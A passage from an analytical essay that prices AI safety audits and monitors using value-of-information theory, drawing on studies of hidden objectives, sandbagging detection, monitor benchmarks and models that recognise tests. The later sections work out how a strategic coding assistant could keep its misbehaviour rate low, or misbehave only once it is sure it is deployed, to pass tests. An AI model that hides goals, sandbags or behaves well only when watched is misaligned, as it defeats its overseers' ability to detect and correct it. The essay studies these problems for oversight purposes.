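Audits are much stronger signals than single readings, so most of their value comes early. The next table assumes that the developer runs several audits with the same error rates (80% and 5%) and independent errors.

| Number of audits | Flags needed to hold the model back | Total value | Added by the last audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31.25 | 31.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 33.94 | 2.69 |
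| 3 | 2 | 39.63 | 5.69 |
| 4 | 2 | 42.44 | 2.81 |
| 5 | 2 | 42.55 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 3 | 44.02 | 1.47 |

The second audit adds only about 2.7, less than a tenth of the first audit's value. If the first audit flags the model, the chance of harm is 46%. A clear result from the second would reduce this to 15%, which is still above 10%, so the developer would hold the model back either way. If the developer can run only one more audit, it is therefore worth running only after a clear result from the first. Its value is then about 2.9, because it catches some of the harmful models that the first one missed.

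The third audit adds more than the second because it makes a majority vote possible. With two audits, a single false alarm is enough to stop a sound model. With three, the developer can overrule one flag if the other two audits find no problem.

These figures depend on the audits making independent errors, which is unlikely if they use the same tools, the same helper models or the same ideas about what a hidden objective looks like. Suppose the second audit repeats the first one's result, right or wrong, half the time and is independent the rest of the time. It then adds 1.34 instead of 2.69, and it would add nothing if it always repeated the first result.

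The effect also depends on which errors the audits share. If the second audit misses exactly the harmful models that the first one missed, it is useless after a clear result, because it can then only raise false alarms. It can still be useful after a flag, provided its false alarms are independent of the first audit's. It would flag every harmful model that the first audit flagged, so a clear second result would prove that the first flag was a false alarm. In the example, this is worth about 4.5, more than a fully independent second audit. A developer would need to know a lot about its audits to use them this way, so for most purposes it is safer to look for a second audit that works differently from the first.

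### Buying one piece at a time

A developer doesn't have to choose the number of audits in advance. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald studied a decision maker who can buy independent signals at a constant price and act whenever she likes. If she loses nothing by waiting, she should buy one signal at a time and stop as soon as she is confident enough in either state. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, credits a 1949 paper by Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick with the general structure of this kind of sequential learning.

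Suppose up to three independent audits are available at 10 each. Buying one audit and acting on it has a net value of 21.25, while committing to all three has a net value of only 9.63. The best plan is to buy one audit and deploy if the result is clear. If the audit flags the model, the developer buys a second. If the second audit also flags the model, the chance of harm rises to 93% and the developer holds the model back. If the second audit is clear, the chance of harm is 15% and a third audit is worth about 54, so the developer buys it and deploys if that result is also clear. This plan uses 1.14 audits on average and has a net value of 22.69.

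The plan reverses the advice for two audits, since the developer now buys the second one after a flag and not after a clear result. After a flag, the second audit alone still can't change the decision. It is valuable because it gives the developer the option to buy a third, which a calculation that looks only one step ahead would leave out. *Wald Revisited* (1998) suggests that this option to keep buying produces a sensible law of demand for information, which economists had long been looking for.

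That working paper was published as *The Optimal Level of Experimentation* (Moscarini and Smith, 2001). It adds two features to Wald's problem. The decision maker is impatient, so delay makes her worse off, and each additional unit of information she buys in a period costs more than the last. The rising cost is realistic because the best researchers are in short supply and teams working at the same time may duplicate one another's findings. Moscarini and Smith also point out that paying a constant price for correlated signals is much like paying a rising price for independent ones. The decision maker must therefore weigh buying a lot of information at once, to avoid delay, against spreading her purchases over time to keep the cost per unit down.

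One version of their model fits the developer's problem closely. A firm can abandon a project and get 0, or build it and either gain or lose. With the developer's payoffs, building is better than abandoning if the chance that the AI model is sound is above 90%. The firm learns continuously and chooses how intensively to learn, n, at a cost of c(n) per unit of time. It abandons the project if its belief in the project falls to a lower threshold, and builds if that belief rises to an upper one. In between, it keeps learning and sets n so that the marginal cost of information equals its marginal benefit.

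It is natural to expect the firm to learn most intensively when it is most uncertain. Moscarini and Smith prove that the intensity instead rises with v, the value of being in the firm's current position. If r is the interest rate, the best n satisfies

n × c′(n) - c(n) = r × v

The right-hand side is the cost of delaying the final decision for a moment. This cost rises with v, so the firm works faster when v is high. If the cost of learning is n², for example, the best intensity is √(r × v), so the firm should work twice as hard when its position is worth 80 as when it is worth 20.

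By this reasoning, a developer should test a model most intensively when it is nearly ready to release it, and test more slowly if the evidence becomes less favorable. Moscarini and Smith note that drug trials similarly go through three phases of increasing size before approval. Their result depends on delay being the main drawback of continuing to test. If the model is already in use while the developer investigates, bad news makes delay more harmful, and the developer would have a reason to test faster.

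### When the buyer cannot fix the date in advance

Jaimungal and Shi's trader could fix her subscription date at the start, but the developer can't, because what it should buy next depends on the results so far. Another audit can be worthless after a few clear results but very valuable after a flag followed by a clear result.

A purchase date can also depend on events for other reasons. *Mean field games with option to buy information* (D'Auria and Fischer, 2026) considers a game with so many players that each one responds only to the overall distribution of the others. A hidden state, which takes one of finitely many values, affects every player's costs. Each player steers a position that random shocks also move, and can pay at any time to see the state.

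In their first solved example, the state is +1 or -1 with equal probability, and each player wants to finish close to it. Moving fast carries a penalty, and the price of seeing the state stays the same until the end. A player should either buy at once or never, because the information is useful only while there is time to move. If the period has length 1, a player's final penalty is the squared distance from the state, and nobody else buys, seeing the state is worth 0.67 at the start and 0.50 halfway through. The value of the information falls over time here, whereas the indifference rate for Jaimungal and Shi's trader rose because her estimate kept going out of date.

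In the second example, the price depends on the time and on the player's position, and D'Auria and Fischer choose it so that the answer has an explicit form. The player buys as soon as

|position| ≤ c × σ × √(T - t)

where σ is the size of the shocks, T - t is the time left and c is a constant. If c, σ and T are all 1, the player must be within 1 of zero at the start, within 0.71 halfway through and within 0.5 after three quarters of the period. A player who begins outside this region buys on a date that depends on the shocks, and may never buy. Competition among the players affects how fast they move once they are informed, but not the boundary of the region.

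In this example, a player's position triggers her purchase, not her belief. The shocks contain no information about the hidden state, so each player thinks the two values equally likely until she pays. The example complements Wald's problem, where the price is constant and only the belief changes. A developer would face both effects if, for example, an audit became cheaper during a pause in training.

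The developer may also have to choose what kind of evidence to collect. Cox, Källblad and Wang (2025), in *A Measure-Valued HJB Perspective on Bayesian Optimal Adaptive Control*, study someone who is trying to learn a fixed hidden quantity and can change her method of observation at any moment. Some methods are more effective and more expensive than others, and the best one depends on what she has learned so far. The problem is much harder than the Gaussian one because, in general, a few numbers can't fully describe her belief. But Cox and colleagues prove that she can get as close as she likes to the best result by changing methods only on fixed dates, if those dates are close enough together. This suggests that a developer could review its choice of monitors on a fixed schedule, such as once a week, and lose little if the reviews are frequent enough.

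Gu and Zhang (2026), in *On Information Controls*, take the most general view and treat the information itself as the thing to choose. For any body of information G, they subtract its cost from the best payoff that a decision maker can achieve with it:

net value of G = best expected payoff using G - cost of G

If information were free, the best choice would be to learn everything, since free information never hurts. Gu and Zhang interpret the cost of information broadly. It can include the time that analysis takes, which a buyer can shorten by paying for better experts or more computing power, and the risk of using the information. Their main example is an insider who decides how much of what he knows to pass to a friend, given the legal risk. They contrast this with Jaimungal and Shi, whose investor pays a price instead of facing legal risk.

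The solution over time assumes that a decision maker who leaves some information unused cannot go back to it later. That would be true of a monitoring team that deletes its logs, but a team that keeps them can re-examine old traffic when a new suspicion arises. Paying to store logs is therefore partly paying for the option to use that information later.

### Screening traffic in stages

Once a model is in use, a monitor judges a stream of items, such as conversations or actions, most of which are harmless. Wald's approach applies to each item separately. The developer buys a cheap signal first and pays for an expensive one only if the first leaves enough doubt. Real monitoring systems, such as the OpenAI system described earlier, work in stages like this.

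Suppose a screen costs 0.1 per item, a full review costs 25, and the screen escalates 5% of items. The average cost per item is

0.1 + 0.05 × 25 = 1.35

compared with 25 for reviewing everything. Most of the 1.35 pays for reviews of false alarms. A screen that cost three times as much but escalated only 2.5% of items would reduce the average to 0.925, so a developer can often save money by spending more on the first stage.

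The screen reduces review costs, but harmful items that pass it never reach a reviewer. Suppose one item in 10,000 is harmful, the screen catches 90% of harmful items with a false alarm rate of 5%, and a full review always gives the right answer in time to prevent the harm. A review is worth its cost if the chance that the item is harmful, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is more than 25.

| Item | Chance that it is harmful | Loss at which a review pays for itself |
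|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the screen | 0.18% | 14,000 |
| Not screened | 0.01% | 250,000 |
| Passed by the screen | 0.001% | 2.4 million |

The two-stage system, including the cost of the screen, pays for itself if a harmful item would cause a loss of more than about 15,000. Reviewing the items that passed the screen is worth the cost only if that loss exceeds 2.4 million. Even then, a second screen that makes different errors would probably be a better purchase than reviewing everything.

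### Where to set the alarm

The developer also has to choose a threshold for each monitor's score. If it knows the stakes, it should lower the threshold until the next case it would flag is just as likely to lose money as to save it, weighted by the amounts. In terms of odds, it should flag a case when

P(score | harmful) / P(score | harmless) > (cost of a false alarm × P(harmless)) / (loss avoided × P(harmful))

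With the payoffs of the release decision, the right-hand side is the familiar 2.1.

Often the developer doesn't know the stakes well enough, or has a fixed number of reviewers. It can then set a false-alarm budget and choose the threshold that catches as many harmful cases as possible within that budget. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes both methods and uses the budget.

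A limit on the false alarm rate implies a cost for each false alarm. For a single audit whose score is, on average, one standard deviation higher for harmful models, the best threshold in the example gives a detection rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 10.6%, and the audit is worth 8.0. Limiting false alarms to 5% lowers detection to 26% and the audit's value to 6.9, and a 1% limit lowers them to 9% and 3.2. A developer that chooses the 5% limit is acting as if holding back a sound model cost it 149 instead of 100, so the limit is too strict if that cost seems too high.

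To set the threshold in practice, the developer runs the monitor on harmless cases that it did not use to build the monitor, and sorts their scores. It might seem enough to choose the score that 5% of these cases exceed, but a small sample could be unrepresentative. Gao gives the number of independent harmless cases needed to be confident that the true rate is within the budget:

number of cases ≥ ln(1 - confidence) / ln(1 - budget)

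To be 95% confident of staying within a 5% false alarm budget, a developer needs at least 59 cases, and with only 59 it must set the threshold at the highest score among them. A 1% budget requires 299 cases. With fewer cases than the budget requires, no threshold meets the standard, and Gao's procedure does not set one. The guarantee covers only false alarms, and it holds only if the cases in use resemble those in the sample. In one of Gao's tests, thresholds intended to give 10% false alarms gave between 18.7% and 20.0%.

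A monitor can also rank cases well but be useless at the threshold the budget allows. Another monitor in that test gave a randomly chosen unsafe attempt a higher score than a safe one 92% of the time, but at the threshold for a 5% budget, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

The developer also has to decide what counts as one case. If a monitor checks an agent ten times during a task, and each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 40% of harmless tasks will set off at least one alarm. With twenty checks, 64% will. To keep false alarms to 5% of tasks with ten checks, the developer would have to limit the false alarm rate of each check to about 0.5%, which takes nearly 600 harmless cases to establish by Gao's formula. If the checks within a task tend to give the same result, fewer harmless tasks will set off an alarm, so the developer can avoid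 much of this work by calibrating on the highest score in each task.

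## What monitoring costs and how well it detects

The audit in the release example has an 80% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, but both numbers are invented. If the false alarm rate stays at 5%, the audit's price in that example is

45 × detection rate - 4.75

An audit that detects 80% of harmful models is worth 31.25, one that detects 30% is worth 8.75, and one that detects less than about 11% is worth nothing. To use such a formula, a developer needs to know what monitors and audits cost and how often they succeed. AI companies have published several cost figures, but detection rates are harder to interpret because almost all of them come from tests in which someone planted the problem for the monitor or audit to find.

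### The cost in compute

The roughly 20% overhead that OpenAI reported in August 2026 is a share of the inference compute that its system monitors. Inference means running a model to produce output, so the figure is not a share of the company's total compute or of all the compute used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts a task many times, and the developer then adjusts it to favour the successful attempts. Only the attempts are inference. If they took 70% of a training run's compute, monitoring them would add about 14% to the run's compute. OpenAI says the overhead varies a lot between workloads.

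The total cost also depends on how much activity the developer monitors. OpenAI's earlier monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools. For Astra, a stronger model that it suspected of having critical hacking abilities, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for this, so the company bears the cost itself, like the buyer in the pricing theory.

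OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers that come before the human response: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation.

Anthropic runs a different kind of monitor at a much lower cost. Its Constitutional Classifiers check conversations for dangerous requests and answers, such as help with making chemical weapons. The first version added 23.7% to compute costs and made the company's model Claude refuse an additional 0.38% of harmless queries. The second version, Constitutional Classifiers++, adds about 1% to compute costs, and it refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic.

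Much of the saving comes from screening every exchange with a probe, which reads numbers that the model computes anyway. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a classifier that needs more compute. That classifier reads the question and the answer together. In tests with human attackers, this more than halved the number of successful attacks but increased compute by 50%, so Anthropic had a strong reason not to run the classifier on every exchange. Anthropic also found that the probe and the classifier detect different things, which makes the second check more valuable than a repeat of the first.

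A developer should not use the 1% figure to budget for monitoring hidden objectives, because these classifiers look for misuse by users. Anthropic can define dangerous content in advance, generate examples of it, and invite people to attack the system. Its testers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. No developer can test a monitor this thoroughly against an unknown objective. OpenAI's system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. It also examines whole sequences of actions, which presumably explains part of its higher cost.

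The release example gives a sense of how much these overheads matter. Suppose a monitor has a 5% false alarm rate and a flag leads the developer to withdraw the model before it does any harm. The monitor's value is then the same as the audit's, and it pays for itself as long as the inference it covers costs less than the following amounts, in units where a sound model earns 100:

| Monitoring overhead | Largest inference bill if detection is 80% | Largest inference bill if detection is 30% |
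|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,125 | 875 |
| 20% | 156 | 44 |
| 23.7% | 132 | 37 |

The monitor is almost certainly worth buying at an overhead of 1%, even if it misses most harmful models, but at 20%, whether it is worth buying could easily depend on its detection rate.

### What makes a monitor expensive

When a monitor is a language model, its cost depends on how much it reads and how often. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* compares several designs. The simplest reads only the agent's current message. Another rereads the entire conversation each time the agent acts. A third makes two passes for each agent message, one to extract relevant quotations and one to score them.

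Suppose a conversation has 60 messages of equal length and the agent writes every second one. The simplest design reads 30 messages in total. The design that rereads everything whenever the agent acts reads 930, or 31 times as many, unless it can reuse its earlier computation. The benchmark also averages several scores for each message, which multiplies the cost again. But Arike and colleagues, cited in the benchmark paper, find that monitors often do better when they see less.

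Compute figures do not include the cost of delay. In August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Many other Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. If the release in the example earned its 100 evenly over a year, losing two weeks would cost about 3.8, more than a tenth of the audit's value. The cost could be higher for a company whose competitors keep going. Constantin reports that Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

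### How well monitors detect

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) studies how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour. The paper scores a monitor by multiplying its detection rate by its true negative rate, the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

This score is convenient when nobody knows the stakes, but it doesn't measure how much an audit is worth. The audit in the example scores 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76. An audit with a 95% detection rate and a 20% false alarm rate gets the same score. With the same payoffs and prior, however, it is worth only 23.75, compared with 31.25 for the audit in the example. Most models in the example are sound, so the additional false alarms cost more than the additional detections save.

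Guan and colleagues found that monitors did much better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Giving a weak monitor more compute also helped, especially when it could read the reasoning. A developer that removes or hides a model's reasoning to save money may therefore get less detection for what it spends on monitoring.

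They also describe a "monitorability tax". A developer can sometimes replace a model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, performs about as well and is easier to monitor, but uses more compute per task. A figure like OpenAI's 20% would not include this tax, because it raises the cost of the model, not of the monitor. In the release example, a tax of 5 would be worth paying if the smaller model raised the detection rate by more than about 11 percentage points.

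Results on misuse look even better. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* tests 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts, in which either the user or a hostile instruction from an outside source leads an agent to do harm. One of its measures is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful transcript gets a higher suspicion score than a harmless one. Monitors that judge the agent's actions score 0.95 for misuse by users and 0.99 for hostile instructions. Monitors that judge the conversation's content score 0.52 for hostile instructions, little better than chance.

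These scores don't show whether the flags came in time, so the benchmark also checks whether a monitor's first flag falls between the agent's first harmful step and the moment it achieves the harmful goal. The median interval is ten messages for misuse by users and only two for hostile instructions. No monitor did well on this timing check for misuse by users, despite the high scores on the other measure.

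Timing directly affects the price. If a monitor flags 80% of harmful models but only half of those flags come early enough to prevent the loss, its useful detection rate is 40%, and its value in the release example falls from 31.25 to 13.25. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to assess it. An hour may be quick enough to stop a long project, but it is too slow to stop an agent from deleting a file or sending stolen data.

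### How well audits detect

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one of the first realistic tests of an audit in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about the objective. Three found it. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internal numbers or training data, did not.

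This was an important demonstration that audits can work, but four teams are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Even if they were independent tests of a single rate, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 99%, which corresponds to prices from 4 to 40 in the release example. All four teams also studied the same model, so the result doesn't show how much harder another objective would have been to find.

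*AuditBench* has many more models, and its results show how much the detection rate depends on the way a behaviour was taught. Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of their 56 models on example conversations that displayed a behaviour, and the other half on invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit the behaviour. The table gives the share of investigations that succeeded, and the value in the release example of an audit with that detection rate and an assumed 5% false alarm rate.

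| Investigator's additional tool | Models | Success rate | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering internal activity to increase honesty | All | 22.3% | 5.3 |
| None, only ordinary conversation | All | 35.5% | 11.2 |
| A helper model that writes varied openings for the target to continue | All | 58.0% | 21.4 |
| The same helper model | Trained on documents, with the weaker training against admissions | 86.6% | 34.2 |

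The best tool still succeeded in 82.6% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the stronger training against admissions. Its advantage was modest on models that had learned from conversations, and largely disappeared when those models also had the stronger training. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity showed a similar pattern. On average, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admissions, a gain that would be worth about 3 in the release example. On the corresponding models that had learned from conversations, the success rate was about 34% with or without these tools.

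A real hidden objective would probably come from neither method. It might develop as a side effect of ordinary training, and *AuditBench* can't show which of its groups a model with such an objective would most resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues also used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator and Llama 3.3 70B as the target, both now far behind the best models. Stronger models might find more as investigators but be harder to audit as targets.

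The success rate also varied widely between behaviours. Using ordinary conversation, the investigator identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. When it could read transcripts from Petri, an automated system that probes a model through many prepared scenarios, it identified deference in 41 runs and the animal welfare behaviour in 37.

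This affects what a second audit would add. If only these two behaviours are possible, each is equally likely, and runs are independent for any given model, a single ordinary run has a 60% chance of success. Two ordinary runs would have an 84% chance if both behaviours were equally hard to find, but at the actual rates they have only a 73% chance, because the second run mostly fails on the same models as the first. An ordinary run combined with a Petri run has an 85% chance.

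### Missing false alarm rates

The prices in the table assume a false alarm rate that *AuditBench* does not measure. The investigator in *AuditBench* would presumably submit ten guesses about a sound model too, so a developer that treated any guess as a flag would hold back every model. The developer therefore has to check the guesses, and these checks will also have errors.

Suppose each check confirms a correct guess 90% of the time and a wrong one 1% of the time, with independent errors. Ten wrong guesses about a sound model would then produce at least one false confirmation 9.6% of the time. With the best tool's 58.0% success rate, the whole procedure would flag about 57% of harmful models and be worth about 16, compared with the 21 in the table.

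*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team prepared five models, only some of which sandbagged, and a second team tried to identify those but could not do so reliably. The most promising method was a small amount of extra training on the test task, which brought out the sandbagging models' full ability. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

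Developers can measure false alarms much more easily for a monitor than for an audit. A monitor checks millions of ordinary exchanges, almost all of them harmless, so Anthropic could estimate a refusal rate as low as 0.05%. An audit tests whole models, so Gao's minimum of 59 harmless cases for a 5% limit on false alarms would mean 59 independent sound models. Few developers have that many models, and they can't be certain the ones they have are sound.

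### Why nobody knows the real detection rate

To measure a detection rate, a developer needs cases that it already knows to be bad. Real hidden objectives aren't labelled, so researchers train models to have them or write transcripts of the harmful actions that such a model might take. The measured rate may be too high or too low. Planted behaviours could be unusually easy to find because researchers choose ones they can describe and check for, or unusually hard, as in *AuditBench*, where every model was also trained not to admit its behaviour. A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

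*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* argues that benchmark results probably overestimate safety, because nobody can list every kind of harm in advance and a real attacker can always try something new. Its transcripts are partly artificial, since a language model played the agent and, in cases of misuse by users, also made up the agent's tool results.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines how AI companies test offline monitors, which review the actions of the companies' internal agents after the agents have taken them. It finds that only OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have published anything about this, and that outsiders can't judge from what they have published how well the monitoring works.

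Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attack transcripts. Later filters may discard some of the flagged transcripts, and Anthropic doesn't report how many reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious cases. If they notice the easiest 20% of bad cases, for example, the monitor's overall detection rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. In the release example, the price is 4.25 at a 20% detection rate and 40.25 at 100%.

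GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures:

- the share of model outputs that they monitor in each type of deployment
- the share of artificial attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also recommends making artificial attacks similar to the real attacks that a company fears, because the second and third figures are otherwise uninformative.

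The following calculation, which is not in GovAI's report, shows why a price needs all of these figures. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the attacks it sees, but only 70% reach a reviewer. The company monitors 80% of its model's output, reviewers escalate 80% of the attacks that reach them, and 75% of those escalations come in time. The chance of stopping an attack is then

0.80 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 ≈ 34%

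A developer that used the monitor's own 90% figure as its detection rate would pay up to 35.75 for monitoring that is worth about 10.4 at a detection rate of 34%.

This assumes that a harmful model makes a single attempt to cause harm. If it makes five attempts, and monitoring has an independent 34% chance of stopping each one, the chance of catching the model at least once is about 87%. Repeated attempts can therefore make up for a weak monitor, but only if the developer can survive the attempts the monitor misses. The monitor's errors are also unlikely to be independent, because an action that looks innocent once will probably look innocent again.

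In its October account of its monitoring, OpenAI says it tests the monitoring with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and attempts by people or systems to defeat it. Recorded incidents are real, but somebody had to notice them first, so they may leave out the cases that are hardest to detect. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses what fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits can each reveal, where each falls short, and whether test results carry over to real use.

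A developer can roughly estimate how many problems it has missed by searching the same traffic with two different methods. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by catching and marking some animals and then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose a monitor finds 40 real problems, a separate review finds 30, and 20 of them are the same. The monitor found two-thirds of the problems that the review found, so its overall detection rate may be about two-thirds, which would put the total number of problems at about 60.

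The method works only if the problems that one search misses are no harder than average for the other to find. If both miss the same subtle cases, the estimated detection rate is too high. OpenAI's comparison with employee reports is a special case of the method, in which the monitor found everything that employees reported. That would imply perfect detection if the problems employees notice were typical of all problems, but GovAI doubts that they are.

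### Pricing an audit whose accuracy is uncertain

A developer can price an audit without knowing its detection rate. Suppose it thinks 80% and 30% are equally likely. If it is risk-neutral, it can use the average, 55%, which gives a price of 20, halfway between the prices at 80% (31.25) and 30% (8.75). Averaging works because each additional percentage point of detection saves the same amount, 0.45, whether the rate starts at 30% or 80%.

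The average detection rate is also enough for a developer with exponential utility to price an audit of a single release, because the rate still affects only the probability of each outcome. If the same audit will cover many releases, uncertainty about the rate also matters, because a poor rate would affect all of them. For a developer with γ = 0.001 that commits to the audit for ten identical releases, this uncertainty lowers the price slightly, from 36.9 to 35.3 per release.

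Uncertainty about accuracy also matters if the developer can reduce it before buying. If the audit costs 20, a risk-neutral developer is indifferent about buying it. If it could first learn the true detection rate, it would buy the audit only if the rate were 80%, and would gain 11.25 half the time. It should pay up to about 5.6 for a test that reveals the rate. If the audit costs only 5, the test is worth nothing, because the developer would buy the audit either way.

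The uncertainty also makes repeating the same audit less valuable. If the developer knew that the detection rate was 55%, a second audit with independent errors would add about 6.6, but it adds only about 3.8 if the rate could be either 80% or 30% and is the same for both audits. When the first audit finds nothing, the tool is more likely to be a poor one, and the second audit uses the same tool.

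If planted objectives are consistently easier to find than real ones, the average detection rate will be too high, and testing more planted objectives will only make the developer more confident in it. A developer that believes the rate is 80% when it is 30% may pay up to 31.25 for an audit worth 8.75. One that believes the rate is 30% when it is 80% will turn down an audit priced at 20 that would have left it 11.25 better off.

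At a prior of 5%, the mistake costs the developer little more than the fee, because it would have deployed the model without the audit anyway. It can do much more damage at a higher prior. Suppose the chance of a harmful objective is 20%, so that the developer would hold the model back if it had no audit. If it believes that the audit detects 80% of harmful models, it thinks that a model that passes has a 5% chance of being harmful, and it deploys the model. By its own calculation, the audit is worth 40. If the audit really detects only 30%, a model that passes has about a 16% chance of being harmful, and the developer's average payoff is

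0.80 × 0.95 × 100 - 0.20 × 0.70 × 900 = -50

The developer would be 50 worse off with a free audit than with no audit. This is consistent with Good's theorem because the developer misreads the evidence.

A developer that would hold a model back without an audit can work out how accurate the audit must be for a clear result to justify releasing the model. In this case, the detection rate must be at least about 58%. The best tool in *AuditBench* has almost exactly that average success rate, so it would be worth only about 0.4 to this developer, even if it did as well on real objectives as on planted ones and had a false alarm rate of 5%.

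## When the model reacts to being watched

So far we have priced signals by assuming that buying one changes neither the hidden state nor the signal's quality. That assumption is reasonable for a share, but an AI model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it, and training can change how much its reasoning reveals.

### Acts that change what there is to learn

In control theory, an act has a dual effect if it changes both the state of a system and how much the controller will later know about it. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described the problem in 1960. Take a machine whose output is

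output = b × u + noise

where u is the setting the controller chooses and b is the unknown strength of the machine's response. If b and the noise each have a variance of 1, one trial at setting u leaves b with a variance of 1/(1 + u²). A setting of 0 teaches the controller nothing, while a setting of 3 leaves only a tenth of the variance. She may therefore choose a setting that is too high for today's purposes because of what she will learn from it.

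Jaimungal and Shi's trader faces no dual effect, because she learns the same amount from the share price whether she holds 600 shares or none. This is partly why she can fix her subscription date in advance. A developer does face a dual effect, since a small first release, for example, produces evidence and some kinds of training can destroy it.

### A free look that does harm

Good's theorem, that free information never hurts, can fail when there is a second player. Suppose a person cannot decline the bet from the first section, which pays +100 or -100 with equal chance. With γ = 0.01, the bet is as bad for her as a sure loss of 43. A risk-neutral insurer offers to take it over for a fee of 10. She accepts, which leaves her 33 better off, and the insurer earns 10 on average.

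Suppose she sees the outcome for free before she deals with the insurer, and the insurer knows this. She will keep the bet if it is going to win and hand it over if it is going to lose. An insurer that charged 10 would then lose 90 on every bet it took, so it withdraws the offer. Her certainty equivalent falls from -10 to -43, which means seeing the outcome early leaves her 33 worse off.

She would gain if she could look without the insurer suspecting. Half the time she would win 100 and half the time she would pay 10, which is worth about +31 to her. The harm comes entirely from the insurer's response. She could avoid it by promising not to look, but only if the insurer could check that she had kept her promise.

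The theorem's proof assumes that she still has her earlier options after looking. Here she can still ask the insurer to take the bet, but the insurer now refuses. In the developer's case, the other player is the model, which may change its behaviour in response to a test.

### Tests that a model may recognise

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a company that tests an AI coding assistant 1,000 times and, if the assistant passes every test, uses it for 10,000 tasks. On each task, the assistant writes either secure code or code with a vulnerability. The company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned, in which case it always aims to write secure code, or misaligned, in which case it prefers to insert vulnerabilities once it is in use. The argument requires only that the assistant behave as if it were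 pursuing a goal, whether or not it has real desires.

Suppose a misaligned assistant inserts a vulnerability in 1% of tasks, whatever the circumstances. Its chance of passing all the tests is then about 0.004%, so a pass is almost conclusive evidence that an assistant is not misaligned in this way. If instead a misaligned assistant can always tell a test from real use, and behaves well in every test, passing gives no evidence about what it will do afterwards.

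The most interesting case is an assistant that can never tell the difference and chooses its rate of misbehaviour, p, to suit its goal. A higher p achieves more if the company uses it but makes it more likely to fail a test. If it gains nothing from secure code, it maximises

(1 - p)^N × p

where N is the number of tests, and the best rate is 1/(N + 1). Kovařík and colleagues work out the results for 1,000 tests, and the other rows below apply their formula.

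| Number of tests | Chance of passing if p is fixed at 1% | Chance of passing if the assistant chooses p | Average vulnerabilities after release if it chooses p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 39% | 909 |
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 10 |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 37% | 1 |

If the assistant is strategic, running 10,000 tests instead of 100 gives the company almost no more information. An assistant that passes still has about a 27% chance of being misaligned. But the additional tests are valuable because they force a misaligned assistant to behave well nearly all the time. The usual value-of-information calculation would leave out this benefit, since it treats the assistant's behaviour as fixed.

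In reality, a system can sometimes tell whether it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues consider an assistant that, on each task, sees either nothing informative or conclusive proof of whether the task is a test. They find that if real tasks often contain proof that they are real, the assistant can wait for that proof before misbehaving. It behaves well whenever it is unsure, so the tests never catch it, and adding more tests makes no difference.

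It takes surprisingly little proof for this to happen. Suppose 1% of real tasks contain it and no tests do. (This calculation is not in their paper.) The assistant now maximises

(1 - p)^N × (0.01 + 0.99 × p)

where p is its rate of misbehaviour when it sees nothing informative. Ten tests catch it 57% of the time, fifty catch it 39% of the time, and 99 or more never catch it. With that many tests, it does best to misbehave only when it is certain that it is in real use, which still produces about 100 vulnerabilities in 10,000 tasks. The first 99 tests restrain the assistant, but every test after that is worth nothing.

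If instead tests are recognisable and real use is not, an assistant that sees no sign of either infers that it is probably in real use, so it misbehaves and a test may catch it. The value of another test therefore depends heavily on whether the assistant can recognise real use. A company might do better to make real tasks look more like its tests than to pay for more tests.

The release example shows how recognition affects the price of an audit. If a share r of harmful models recognise the audit and behave well during it, the audit is worth

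36 × (1 - r) - 4.75

This is 13.25 if half of them recognise it, compared with 31.25 if none do, and zero if more than about 87% do.

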